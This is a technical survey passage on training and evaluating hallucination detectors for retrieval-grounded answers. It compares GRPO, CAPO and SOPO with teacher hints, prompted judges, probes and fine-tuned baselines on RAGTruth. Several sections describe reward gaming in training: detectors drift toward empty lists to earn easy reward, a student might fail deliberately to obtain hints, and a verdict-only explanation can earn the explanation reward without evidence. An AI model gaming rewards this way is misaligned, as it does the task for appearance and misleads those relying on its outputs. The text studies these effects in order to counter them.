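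A different source of reasoning worked much less well. Dong and colleagues gave a larger Qwen model the training inputs and the annotated spans, and had it write reasoning that ended in the known answer. They then trained the four-billion-weight model on 10,000 of these texts, starting from a version already trained on the Gemini attempts. Span-level F1 averaged only 50.1 over ten test runs, and response-level F1 was 79.1. One possible reason is that a model given the answer can write a convincing justification without searching for the error, so the training texts contain no examples of the search. Lynx's training reasons also came from a model that had been given the label, so this result is a little worrying for that approach, though Lynx only has to learn to give a verdict, not to locate the error.

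## Training detectors to reason with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning removes the need for written examples of reasoning. The model writes its own reasoning, a program scores the spans it lists at the end, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Su and colleagues used this method to train RL4HS, a detector based on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They had no reasoning examples, so they skipped supervised training.

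### The best of many attempts

Before training anything, Su and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps ordinary models find unsupported spans in RAGTruth. They prompted the models either to write numbered reasoning steps before listing the spans or to list the spans immediately. On a single attempt, reasoning made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B's average span-level F1 (16.2 with reasoning, 16.0 without). The 14B model did slightly worse with reasoning (27.3 against 29.4).

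The models then tried each example up to 100 times, and only the attempt that best matched the annotations was kept. Scores rose with both prompts, but much more with reasoning, and the gap widened with more attempts. So the 7B model could often produce a good list by reasoning, but not reliably.

Nobody could use a detector this way, because picking the best attempt requires knowing the answer. But the answers are available during training. If training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, a single attempt should score closer to the best of several attempts before training.

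Some of the benefit of reasoning in this test may be luck. The model's reasoning varies between attempts, so 100 attempts with reasoning probably produce more varied lists than 100 direct answers, and more varied lists are more likely to include a close match even if the reasoning is poor. This variety is still useful, since a model can't learn through reinforcement learning if all its attempts are the same.

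### Scoring attempts against each other

The reward for an attempt is

R = 1, if the detector lists nothing and the annotators marked nothing

R = span-level F1 for that response, otherwise

The detector therefore gets a reward of 0 if it flags a clean response or returns an empty list for a faulty one. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning.

The training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers first developed for mathematical reasoning. It compares several attempts at the same example, 16 in the case of RL4HS. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

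A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here R_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose a detector makes four attempts at the ultrasound answer:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty list | 0 | −1.43 |
| "20 and 32 weeks" | 0.41 | −0.33 |
| The whole line | 0.72 | +0.50 |
| The annotated span | 1.00 | +1.26 |

Training would discourage the second attempt, which quotes little besides the wrong numbers, and encourage the third, which flags the whole line. Character F1 gives higher scores to markings about as long as the annotators', so a detector trained on this reward learns to mark spans of about that length.

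The update then maximises the average of

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i)

where ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps ρ_i within the limits shown, so that a single update can't change the model too much. Su and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.28. Once a good attempt has become 28% more likely, the update gains nothing by raising its probability further.

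Unlike cross-entropy training, this method can use any score that a program can compute from the finished list. But the advantage applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning, so training also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to produce a good list.

### The drift towards empty lists

A detector trained this way tends to report fewer and fewer hallucinations as training continues. When Su and colleagues trained the 7B model with plain GRPO, precision stayed high but recall gradually fell. They had already given faulty examples more weight to make the two classes count equally, so a surplus of clean examples can't be the cause.

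The cause is that an empty list is an easy way to earn a full reward. On a clean response, the detector only has to write nothing. On a faulty one, it has to find the right words, and most attempts by a weak model fail. Consider four attempts at each:

- On the clean response, two attempts list nothing and two flag something. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1.
- On the faulty response, one attempt lists nothing, two flag the wrong words and one is partly right. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0.41, and the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73.

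Across both responses, the three empty lists have an average advantage of +0.47 and the five non-empty lists have an average of −0.28. A model that can't yet tell the two responses apart will therefore learn to return an empty list more often. On the faulty response, an empty list's advantage is also no lower than that of a list that flags the wrong words. Su and colleagues measured the advantages for the untrained 7B model's outputs and found the same bias toward empty lists on all three RAGTruth tasks.

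Lowering the reward for a correct empty list, say from 1 to 0.5, has no effect with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any scaling that applies to the whole group. The rewards 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the advantages are still +1, +1, −1, −1.

Su and colleagues therefore multiply the advantage by 0.5 for every clean example, after this division. They chose 0.5 on validation data and call the method class-aware policy optimization (CAPO). The clean response above now gives advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The average advantage of an empty list falls from +0.47 to +0.14, so the bias shrinks but doesn't disappear.

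For the 7B model, CAPO raised average recall from 47.3 to 51.2 and lowered precision from 64.9 to 62.9. F1 rose from 54.2 to 55.9. Most of the gain came from the restaurant overviews, where F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4. On news summaries, it fell from 51.2 to 50.9.

Shrinking the reward can work if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Su and colleagues tried this with a variant called Dr.GRPO and concluded that it was worse than standard GRPO, but with a reward of 0.5 for a correct empty list, its F1 was 54.7, slightly above GRPO's 54.2. The paper also wrongly states that a larger reward increases recall. In its results, recall fell from 52.3 to 45.8 as the reward rose from 0.1 to 1.0, as one would expect if a larger reward encourages empty lists.

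CAPO, as Su and colleagues describe it, scales advantages by the class of the example, giving clean examples half the weight in training. Every attempt at an example is scaled equally, so the advantages in each group still add up to zero (for example, +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5), which GRPO relies on. Dong and colleagues call CAPO mathematically unsound because they argue that scaling the advantages afterwards stops them adding up to zero. That is true if the scaling differs between attempts in the same group. The instability that Dong and colleagues observed came from a different kind of scaling, which depended on the length of each attempt.

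A better objection is that CAPO doesn't always improve F1 much. When they trained a 4B Qwen3 model with both algorithms, CAPO again raised recall (from 55.1 to 58.7) and lowered precision (from 66.4 to 62.2), but F1 hardly changed, at 60.2 for GRPO and 60.4 for CAPO. The correction seems to reliably shift the balance between missed errors and false alarms, while its effect on F1 depends on the initial balance.

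### RL4HS against supervised training

Su and colleagues compared RL4HS with supervised detectors based on the same models. The supervised detectors wrote the list without reasoning first. The span scores are averages over the three RAGTruth tasks.

| Detector | Span-level F1 | Response-level F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT-7B | 50.1 | 77.1 |
| RL4HS-7B | 55.9 | 77.1 |
| SFT-14B | 55.4 | 77.9 |
| RL4HS-14B | 58.3 | 78.0 |

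Reinforcement learning improved span-level F1 by about as much as doubling the size of the model, but it did not improve the verdict. Most of the F1 gain for the 7B model came from precision, which rose from 54.1 to 62.9, while recall rose from 47.0 to 51.2.

The 7B version of RL4HS is 6.8 points ahead on summaries and 5.6 points ahead on restaurant overviews. Its scores on both tasks are fairly stable, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.5 or less. In question answering it is 5.1 points ahead, but the standard deviation is 4.4. The 14B version scored lower than the 7B version on question answering (54.8 against 56.4), probably because of noise.

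The advantage also holds with less data. When Su and colleagues trained on a third of the RAGTruth training set, the 7B task scores averaged 53.5 for RL4HS and 47.8 for SFT. (The paper prints averages of 54.2 and 48.8, which don't match its task scores.) RL4HS did better with a third of the examples than SFT did with all of them. The gap was smaller when they trained and tested on PsiloQA, where RL4HS scored 75.5 and SFT scored 73.0.

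A better-tuned supervised baseline might well have closed part of the gap with the detectors trained by reinforcement learning. The baseline used a learning rate of 0.000001, a twentieth of the rate that Niu and colleagues used for Llama-2-13B, though it trained for up to five epochs rather than one, which makes up for some of the difference. Su and colleagues don't report trying other rates. On question answering, their supervised detectors scored 51.3 and 53.9, below the 58.2 of the much older Llama-2-13B detector, but on summaries they scored 44.1 and 52.7 against its 38.8.

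The comparison also changes two things at once. RL4HS is trained with a reward based on F1, and it reasons before it answers. Su and colleagues credit the reasoning, but the reward alone could teach a detector to quote spans of about the right length. They did not report training a detector with the same reward and no reasoning, which would separate the two effects.

### What the reasoning looks like

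The published examples of RL4HS's reasoning are not very reassuring. In one, a restaurant overview mentions "catering services", which the data record doesn't list. RL4HS correctly flagged this claim, which the untrained model had missed. Su and colleagues describe RL4HS's reasoning as a systematic check of the claim against the record, but the reasoning text is vaguer. It describes the phrase as inconsistent with the data and possibly a typo, without mentioning that the record has no entry for catering.

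In another example, reasoning causes an error. The record for a comedy club gives its Friday hours as 18:00 to 23:00, and the overview correctly lists them as 6 PM to 11 PM. RL4HS converted 23:00 to 9 PM and flagged the overview's hours as wrong. A detector that did not reason through the conversion might not have flagged them.

In a third, better example, a sentence in an answer about blood cells describes their shapes. RL4HS writes that none of the three passages covers shape or structure, then flags the sentence.

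The paper on RLSeek, a system presented at ACL 2026, attributes detection errors to reasoning that does not quote the source. The reasoning in the catering example has this fault, even though the final list was right. If the detector had to copy out the relevant part of the record first, a reader could at least see what it had compared. The RL4HS reward does not encourage this.

### Hints from a teacher

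With GRPO, a detector learns nothing from an example when every attempt gets the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. This happens with easy examples, where every attempt succeeds, and with hard ones, where every attempt fails. Losing the hard examples matters more, since they contain the errors that the detector most needs to learn about.

SOPO (Socratic guided policy optimization), the method that Dong and colleagues developed, deals with hard examples by giving hints. The detector in training, called the student, is a 4B Qwen3 model. The teacher is a larger Qwen3 model with 80 billion weights, which stays fixed. Training on one example goes as follows:

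1. The student writes its reasoning and a list of spans.
2. A program computes the span-level F1. If it is above 0.6, the attempt ends there. The threshold is well below 1 so that the student doesn't try too hard to match annotations that may be wrong.
3. If the score is lower, the teacher gives feedback with a probability of 0.6. Otherwise the attempt ends.
4. The student reads the feedback and tries again, up to a limit of six turns.

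The teacher sees the correct spans but must not reveal them. It writes one paragraph about the first faulty step in the student's reasoning, then another that asks a leading question. If the student had accepted the ultrasound answer, the teacher might point to the step where the student approved weeks 20 to 32 and ask which weeks the passage gives for the best pictures. This nearly gives the answer away, but the student still has to find the weeks in the passage and choose the words to quote.

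A student could learn to fail on purpose to get a hint, so Dong and colleagues penalize the use of hints. They average the scores over all the turns, then take off 20% for each turn after the first. A student that scores 0.41, gets a hint and then finds the exact span has an average of 0.71, which the penalty reduces to 0.56. Another attempt that flags the whole line on the first turn keeps its score of 0.72. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out a reduction in the reward for every correct empty list, but it doesn't cancel out this penalty, because the penalty applies to only some of the attempts in a group.

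The student needed an average of 1.57 turns per attempt. After training, it works in a single turn without a teacher.

Dong and colleagues also tried other kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after a poor attempt | Span-level F1 |
| --- | --- |
| None (GRPO) | 60.19 |
| Analysis only | 59.49 |
| A brief instruction, such as to check the numbers again | 60.81 |
| Analysis and the correct facts | 61.65 |
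| Question only | 62.25 |
| Analysis and question (SOPO) | 63.31 |

Telling the student the correct facts led to a lower test score than making it find them. The student's training rewards were almost as high with the facts as without, so it probably came to rely on them. The order of the other rows is less certain, since several differ by only about a point and nobody repeated the training runs.

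The benefit of SOPO over GRPO also varies with the student model. It was 1.9 points for a 1.7B model, 3.1 for the 4B model and only 0.4 for an older 8B model. Dong and colleagues suggest that the 8B model is weaker at reasoning despite its size.

For one group of very short errors, the reported average F1 was 0.557 with SOPO and 0.309 with GRPO. However, the group covers only half a percentile of the range of span lengths, so it may contain only about five of the 943 faulty responses that Su and colleagues count in the RAGTruth test set. Hints made little difference for the shortest errors, such as a single wrong number.

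### How much of SOPO's gain comes from reinforcement learning

Dong and colleagues list a supervised baseline, Baseline-SFT-4B, beside their detectors trained with reinforcement learning.

| Detector | Span precision | Span recall | Span-level F1 | Response-level F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 84.7 |
| GRPO | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 84.0 |
| CAPO | 62.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 83.9 |
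| SOPO | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 84.8 |

SOPO scores 4.6 points higher than SFT at span level but only 0.1 higher at response level, where GRPO and CAPO score slightly lower than SFT. As with RL4HS, reinforcement learning improves how well a detector locates errors, but not how well it decides whether a response has any.

SOPO and SFT have nearly equal verdict scores but make different errors. SOPO's response-level precision is 88.0 against 83.4 for SFT, and its recall is 81.9 against 86.0. With 943 faulty responses, SOPO raises about 55 fewer false alarms but misses about 40 more faulty responses. Some of the drift towards empty lists seems to remain. Someone checking medical answers might prefer the supervised detector because it misses fewer faulty responses, even though it is worse at marking the exact words.

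Dong and colleagues don't explicitly say how they trained the SFT baseline. It is presumably the model produced by their "cold start", the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. In that stage, they trained the 4B model for three epochs, at a learning rate of 0.000007, on reasoning that Gemini-2.5-Flash had written for 5,090 of the 15,090 RAGTruth training examples.

If so, the comparison favours reinforcement learning. The SFT baseline learned from a third of the training examples, while GRPO, CAPO and SOPO started from the same model and then trained on the other 10,000. Part of the 4.6-point difference could come from the extra data. The fairest test would train the supervised detector on all 15,090 examples, with reasoning that Gemini wrote and selected in the same way. One supervised detector did train on the other 10,000 and scored only 50.1, but it doesn't provide this test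 because the reasoning it learned from came from a model that had already seen the answers.

The comparison between SOPO and GRPO is cleaner because both had the same starting point and examples. Over ten test runs each, SOPO averaged 63.3 and GRPO 59.5, and the 95% interval for the difference is 1.3 to 6.6 points. SOPO used about 19% more computation, but a version stopped early to match GRPO's computation still averaged 63.0. The interval accounts for variation in the test examples and in the detectors' output, but not between training runs, since each detector was trained once. The researchers also selected the ten runs by span-level F1, which makes the averages a little harder to interpret.

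Reinforcement learning takes more compute than supervised training. SOPO took 316 GPU-hours on 20 A800 chips, and GRPO took 286. LettuceDetect, a supervised detector, was trained on a single GPU.

### Two ways of averaging

The scores for RL4HS and SOPO are not directly comparable, because the two papers combine the RAGTruth tasks differently. Su and colleagues compute F1 for each task and average the three results. Dong and colleagues pool the characters from all the tasks before computing F1, so the restaurant overviews count for more. The test sets also differ slightly, with 2,675 responses in Su and colleagues' and 2,700 in Dong and colleagues'.

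Dong and colleagues estimated pooled scores for RL4HS from its published precision and recall. Conversely, one can average the task scores in their results.

| Detector | Average of the three tasks | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RL4HS-7B | 55.9 | 56.9 |
| RL4HS-14B | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| SFT-4B | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| SOPO-4B | 61.9 | 63.3 |

SOPO has the highest score on both the task average and the pooled score. RL4HS-14B beats LettuceDetect-large by two points on the task average but trails it by 0.6 on the pooled score. LettuceDetect-large is a small token classifier that does no reasoning and was trained only with supervised learning. It is weak on summaries, with an F1 of 44.6, and summaries count for a third of the task average. On question answering, it scores 64.4, higher than SOPO's 63.9.

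Averaging probably also explains why the response-level scores in the two papers look so different. SOPO's pooled score is 84.8, but its three task scores average 78.9, close to the 78.0 reported for RL4HS-14B. The SFT baseline's task scores average 79.4, so by this measure it is slightly better than SOPO at response-level detection.

The choice of training method matters less than the headline scores suggest, at least on RAGTruth. Reinforcement learning probably adds a few points of span-level F1 to a generative detector, but a small classifier can score about as well as RL4HS without it. A user who only needs to know whether a response contains a hallucination has little reason to use reinforcement learning.

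### Rewarding a verdict and an explanation

Reinforcement learning can also train a detector to explain its verdict. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector with eight billion weights that reads a document and a single claim, writes an explanation and then decides whether the document supports the claim, without marking spans.

The first stage is again supervised. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, writes an explanation and a verdict for claims from existing datasets. Si and colleagues discard an example if the verdict disagrees with the dataset's label, or if the explanation doesn't make the correct label more probable for the model they will train. They also test whether each example, used as a demonstration, helps that model with at least half of a varied set of other claims. This test is meant to prevent the first two filters from leaving only easy examples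 of a few kinds.

GRPO then trains the detector with a reward that has three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

R = R_pred + R_exp + R_format

R_pred is 1 if the verdict is correct, and R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout. R_exp is 1 if an untrained Llama-3.1-8B model reaches the correct verdict after reading the document, the claim and the explanation. Correct "supported" and "unsupported" verdicts score the same, so this reward lacks the span reward's built-in preference for clean verdicts.

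R_exp is a clever way to score explanations without human readers. If a claim is so easy that the Llama model gets it right whatever the explanation says, every attempt earns the point and GRPO's normalisation cancels it. But an explanation that confidently states the right verdict without evidence can also earn the point, if the Llama model simply accepts the verdict. A stricter version could remove any statement of the verdict from the explanation before the Llama model reads it.

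## Why fine-tuned detectors are hard to beat on benchmarks

The claim that fine-tuned detectors are hard to beat rests on four premises, some of them much better supported than others:

- General models that only receive a prompt score lower.
- Detectors that work in other ways, such as by reading a model's internal activity, score lower too.
- The fine-tuned detectors in published comparisons are good ones, so beating them means something.
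- A high score means that a detector does what its users need.

### Prompted judges

When Niu and colleagues released RAGTruth, they compared their Llama-2-13B detector with two prompted OpenAI models on 2,700 test responses. About 943 of these contain an error, so a program that flagged every response would have a precision of 34.9%.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Response-level F1 | Span-level F1 |
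| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagging everything | 34.9 | 100 | 51.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 37.1 | 92.3 | 52.9 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 46.9 | 97.9 | 63.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 52.7 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was barely better than flagging everything. GPT-4-turbo missed only about 20 faulty responses, but it flagged about 1,970 in total, more than twice the number that contain an error. On the restaurant overviews, it had 100% recall and 64.3% precision. That precision is close to the share of overviews with errors, so the model probably flagged nearly every overview.

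Newer judges have closed much of the gap with fine-tuned detectors. Su and colleagues prompted several OpenAI models to reason first and then list the unsupported spans. The table compares three of these models with fine-tuned detectors by span-level F1 on each RAGTruth task.

| Detector | Summaries | Question answering | Overviews | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, prompted | 36.5 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 42.2 |
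| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 43.9 | 47.2 | 42.5 | 44.5 |
| o3, prompted | 48.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 44.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 50.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 38.8 | 58.2 | 53.5 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 52.7 | 53.9 | 59.6 | 55.4 |

Averaged over the three tasks, o3 scores about one point higher than the two smaller fine-tuned detectors and four points lower than the largest. The small lead depends on averaging the task scores. If we pool the characters from all three tasks instead, o3 scores 51.8, below Llama-2-13B's 52.7.

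A stronger general model isn't always better at detecting hallucinations. GPT-5 scored nine points below o3, an earlier model, and two points below its smaller version. It marked 71.2% of the annotated characters, more than any fine-tuned detector in the table, but only 30.0% of the characters it marked were annotated.

The prompt may partly explain why prompted judges score lower than fine-tuned detectors. Dong and colleagues publish a prompt in the same style, in which the judge must decide whether the article "contains hallucinations", with no definition of the term and no explanation that an empty field in a restaurant record means "unknown". A judge given this prompt has to guess the rule about empty fields, which accounts for 11.5% of RAGTruth's spans, while a fine-tuned detector is trained on thousands of examples of it.

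The clearest evidence comes from comparing prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.0 when prompted and 50.1 after supervised training, and the 14B version went from 29.4 to 55.4. The pooled score of Dong and colleagues' Qwen3-4B rose from 43.6 to 58.7. A prompted Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights scored 44.8, so on this benchmark training helped far more than using a model over seven times the size. Some of the 4B model's gain may have come from the written reasoning that Gemini-2.5-Flash supplied for the training.

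Fine-tuned detectors have a smaller advantage when judging whole responses, and sometimes none. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B beat a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge on RAGTruth question answering, with an F1 of 0.671 to 0.617. The judge caught roughly 25 more faulty answers but raised about 85 more false alarms. Because the researchers chose Mistral's cutoff for flagging answers on the test data, a fair comparison would probably show a smaller lead.

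On TRIVIA+, the judge was ahead, with 0.694 to 0.663. The length of the context accounts for much of this lead.

| Length of context, in characters | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.702 | 0.722 |
| Over 5,000 | 0.504 | 0.621 |

Mistral and the judge are nearly equal on short and medium contexts, but the judge is far ahead on long ones. Mistral had little training on long contexts because its training set left out the longest examples. A detector that accepts longer inputs might do better. RAGTruth's question-answering contexts are at most about 2,800 characters long, too short to reveal this weakness.

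All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Even Dong and colleagues' 2026 comparison takes its GPT-5 and o3 scores from Su and colleagues. General models have become much stronger since then. o3 was already so close to the fine-tuned detectors that the newest models might beat them, but GPT-5's result is a reason not to assume that they would.

### Detectors that work in other ways

Many detectors rely on signals other than a direct comparison of the response's text with the context, and some of these are available only to people who run the model themselves. The table lists the access each type of detector needs and its score on RAGTruth. The scores use different measures, so they can be compared only roughly.

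| Detector | What it needs | Score on RAGTruth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SelfCheckGPT | Several more responses from the model that wrote the answer | Response-level F1 of 58.8 |
| Cross-examination | Two language models that can question each other | Response-level F1 of 49.4 |
| ReDeEP | Attention inside an open model | Response-level F1 of 61 to 63, probably on question answering only |
| Multi-view attention | Attention inside an open model, plus labelled examples | Average span-level F1 of 49.1 |
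| Hidden-state probe | An open model's internal activity, plus labelled examples | Token-level F1 of up to 0.59 on a small subset |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | The context and response, plus labelled examples for training | Response-level F1 of 78.7, span-level F1 of 52.7 |

SelfCheckGPT is based on the idea that facts a model has learned tend to recur across its answers, while hallucinated details tend to vary. In Niu and colleagues' version, the model that wrote the answer produced three more, and GPT-3.5-turbo checked each sentence of the original answer against them instead of the source text. This works badly if the model misstates the source in the same way every time. For example, if all the answers recommend weeks 20 to 32 for the best ultrasound pictures, the check misses the error because the answers agree.

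Cross-examination, in which one model questions another to expose inconsistencies, scored below 51.8, the score for flagging everything. On RAGTruth question answering, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found that SelfCheckGPT did only slightly better than flagging everything (about 0.34 versus 0.30). But on TRIVIA+, SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.675, just above the fine-tuned Mistral's 0.663.

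ReDeEP uses attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. With Llama-2-7B, its F1 fell from 0.630 on RAGTruth to 0.535 on TRIVIA+. It also couldn't process 14% to 22% of TRIVIA+ responses because their contexts were too long.

Multi-view attention comes closest to a fine-tuned detector of the same size. Its average span-level F1 of 49.1 is a point below that of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, and it recovered more of the annotated characters (55.5% compared with 47.0%). But it also learned from labelled examples, so its score is as much evidence for the value of labels as for the value of attention.

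Dong and colleagues' list of response-level scores contains one apparent exception to the general pattern. A detector called Grounded in Context has an F1 of 90.1 on question answering and 86.2 on summaries, compared with 73.0 and 73.6 for their own supervised detector. On restaurant overviews, it scores only 72.2, compared with 91.7 for theirs. Every other detector in the list does best on the overviews, most of which contain an error. Grounded in Context may do worst on them because its scores measure how well it identifies clean responses. By that measure, a program that called every answer clean would score about 90 on question answering.

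*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors that use extra responses, token probabilities or hidden states (the numbers a model computes for each token). Four open models wrote new responses to the RAGTruth inputs, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them. The best detector for each model used hidden states and had an AUROC between 70 and 84 (out of 100, where guessing gives 50), but no detector was reliably good across models. PRISM, a supervised detector, reached 80.2 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 60.3 for Qwen3-8B. MIND, which doesn't need human labels, reached 83.7 for Qwen3-14B but only 65.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

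Access to hidden states did not help on average. For Qwen3-14B, detectors that used hidden states averaged 63.9 on RAGTruth and those that used token probabilities averaged 66.8. The simplest probability method, which measures how improbable the response was under the model that wrote it, scored 73.8. Li, Fang and colleagues did not include a detector fine-tuned to read the context and response as text, so their results don't show how these methods compare with one.

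A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained to recognise hallucinations from a language model's internal numbers. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained probes to label the first token of each unsupported span and the tokens that continue it. They tested the probes on a small set of RAGTruth answers written by Mistral-7B. With Mistral's own hidden states, the best F1 was 0.28 for first tokens and 0.46 for continuation tokens. Probes reached 0.35 and 0.59 with hidden states from Gemma 2, a model with two billion weights, as it processed the same answers.

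This makes probes more practical, because they no longer need access to the model that wrote the answer. Anyone can run an open model over the finished text and read its hidden states. The evidence is thin, since the test set has only 57 first tokens and each probe was trained once. Such a probe is very similar to a token classifier like LettuceDetect. Both turn a language model's hidden states into labels, but fine-tuning can also change the model to make those hidden states more useful. This is probably why probes have trouble beating fine-tuned classifiers when there is enough labeled training data, although Gupta and Buscaldi did not compare the two.

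### How good the fine-tuned baselines are

Whether a new detector beats a fine-tuned one in a paper's experiments depends a lot on how well the researchers trained the fine-tuned one. Across four papers, five generative detectors fine-tuned on RAGTruth had span-level F1 scores ranging from 39.8 to 59.5 on question answering.

| Base model | Trained by | Training examples | Epochs | Learning rate | Span-level F1, question answering |
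| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yamada and Arase | 7,992 answers and summaries | 1 | 0.00002 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Su and colleagues | All three RAGTruth tasks | Up to 5 | 0.000001 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Su and colleagues | All three RAGTruth tasks | Up to 5 | 0.000001 | 53.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | Niu and colleagues | All three RAGTruth tasks | 1 | 0.00002 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Dong and colleagues | Probably 5,090, with written reasoning | 3 | 0.000007 | 59.5 |

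The scores don't follow the size or age of the models. The smallest model did best, and Llama-2-13B, the oldest, came second. LettuceDetect-large, a token classifier with only 396 million weights, scored 64.4. One of Su and colleagues' detectors had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across repeated runs on this task, so some of the gaps could be noise, but a range of 20 points is too large for that.

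It's unclear why the weakest run did poorly. Yamada and Arase followed Niu and colleagues' recipe with a newer base model and kept 4,134 of the 5,034 question-answering examples. They mainly left out the restaurant overviews, which contain most of RAGTruth's annotated spans, so their detector saw far fewer examples in which the correct output was a non-empty list. This may have made it too cautious, since it recovered only 35.6% of the annotated characters, compared with 60.8% for the Llama-2-13B detector.

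The same run did well on summaries, scoring 47.6, almost nine points above Llama-2-13B. A single average may therefore hide a baseline's weakness on one task. Scores on the overviews vary much less, from 53.5 to 60.5 across the four detectors trained on them.

A weak baseline can make a new method look much better than it is. Yamada and Arase's own detector scored 54.8 on question answering. The following figures show how the same result would look beside each of the other detectors:

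- 15.0 points ahead of the Llama-3.1-8B baseline
- 3.5 points ahead of Qwen2.5-7B
- 0.9 points ahead of Qwen2.5-14B
- 3.4 points behind Llama-2-13B
- 4.7 points behind Qwen3-4B
- 9.6 points behind LettuceDetect-large

Yamada and Arase report LettuceDetect-large's higher score beside their own, and they recommend their detector mainly for its high recall (82.7% on this task). A paper that included only the Llama baseline could have accurately reported a 15-point improvement. The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on the baseline. RL4HS-7B is five points ahead of its own supervised baseline on question answering, but its score of 56.4 is still below what Niu and colleagues got from Llama-2-13B with one epoch of ordinary training.

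The published evidence probably understates how hard fine-tuned detectors are to beat. The right comparison for a new method is the best published score on the same test set, or a baseline tuned as carefully as the new method.

### What training teaches

Training might improve a detector's understanding of the source or teach it how the annotators marked errors. The scores give some evidence about which matters more.

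Dividing span-level recall by precision gives the amount of text a detector marks relative to the annotators, because the overlap cancels out. These are the pooled span-level results on RAGTruth:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Text marked, relative to annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 18.4 | 60.9 | 3.3 times |
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7 | 71.1 | 2.3 times |
| o3, prompted | 43.8 | 63.2 | 1.4 times |
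| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 44.7 | 24.3 | 0.5 times |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 55.6 | 50.2 | 0.9 times |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 57.5 | 59.9 | 1.0 times |
| LettuceDetect-large, fine-tuned | 64.9 | 54.0 | 0.8 times |

The OpenAI judges in the table mark too much, while Qwen3-32B marks only half as much as the annotators did. But the fine-tuned detectors all mark about the right amount, even though they differ in size, design and base model. At response level, the Llama-2-13B detector flagged about 990 responses, close to the true number of 943.

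These amounts are measured, but it is inferred, fairly safely, that the detectors learned them from the labels. The training examples show how common errors are and how long a typical span is, and a judge's prompt doesn't include either.

Training may also teach a detector the finer details of the annotators' rule, but this is less certain. The best evidence is Niu and colleagues' results for each type of error, which give the share of annotated characters that a detector flagged.

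| Type of error | GPT-4-turbo, prompted | Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evident conflict | 66.3 | 38.3 |
| Subtle conflict | 63.4 | 2.5 |
| Evident baseless information | 60.4 | 55.8 |
| Subtle baseless information | 49.8 | 52.9 |

GPT-4-turbo has higher recall for three of the four types, as expected, since it marks over three times as much text. The exception is subtle baseless information, which covers inferred details like the "cooked onions". People can reasonably disagree about these, so a detector has to learn how this team labelled them. The fine-tuned detector is weakest on conflicts, where the source determines whether the text is wrong and labelling conventions should matter less.

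This pattern fits the idea that training mostly teaches conventions, but doesn't prove it. Conflicts are also rarer in the training data, which could explain the poor results on its own. One test would be to have a judge give each span a confidence score and use the training labels only to choose a cutoff. If this closed most of the gap, the fine-tuned detector's main advantage would be having learned how much to mark.

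### Whether the score matches what users want

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, but users may not. On the RAGTruth test set, GPT-4-turbo missed about 20 faulty responses and raised about 1,045 false alarms. The Llama-2-13B detector missed about 182 and raised about 229. Switching from the detector to the judge therefore catches 162 more faulty responses at the price of 816 more false alarms, or about five for each one. Someone who thinks a missed error is more than five times as bad as a false alarm should prefer GPT-4-turbo, despite its much lower F1. (Above about 36 times, it would be better to skip the detector and treat every response as suspect.)

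The ratio might well be above five for a checker of medical answers. False alarms would matter more for a program that only warns people reading restaurant descriptions, so the fine-tuned detector would be the better choice there.

Precision also depends on how often responses contain errors. If only 10% of responses were faulty and each system kept its recall and false-alarm rate, GPT-4-turbo's precision would fall to about 16% and the fine-tuned detector's to about 41%. The fine-tuned detector would still lead, but most of its alarms would be false. An error rate this low is realistic when a detector checks a good model, since GPT-4 made errors in only about 5% of its answers to RAGTruth's questions.

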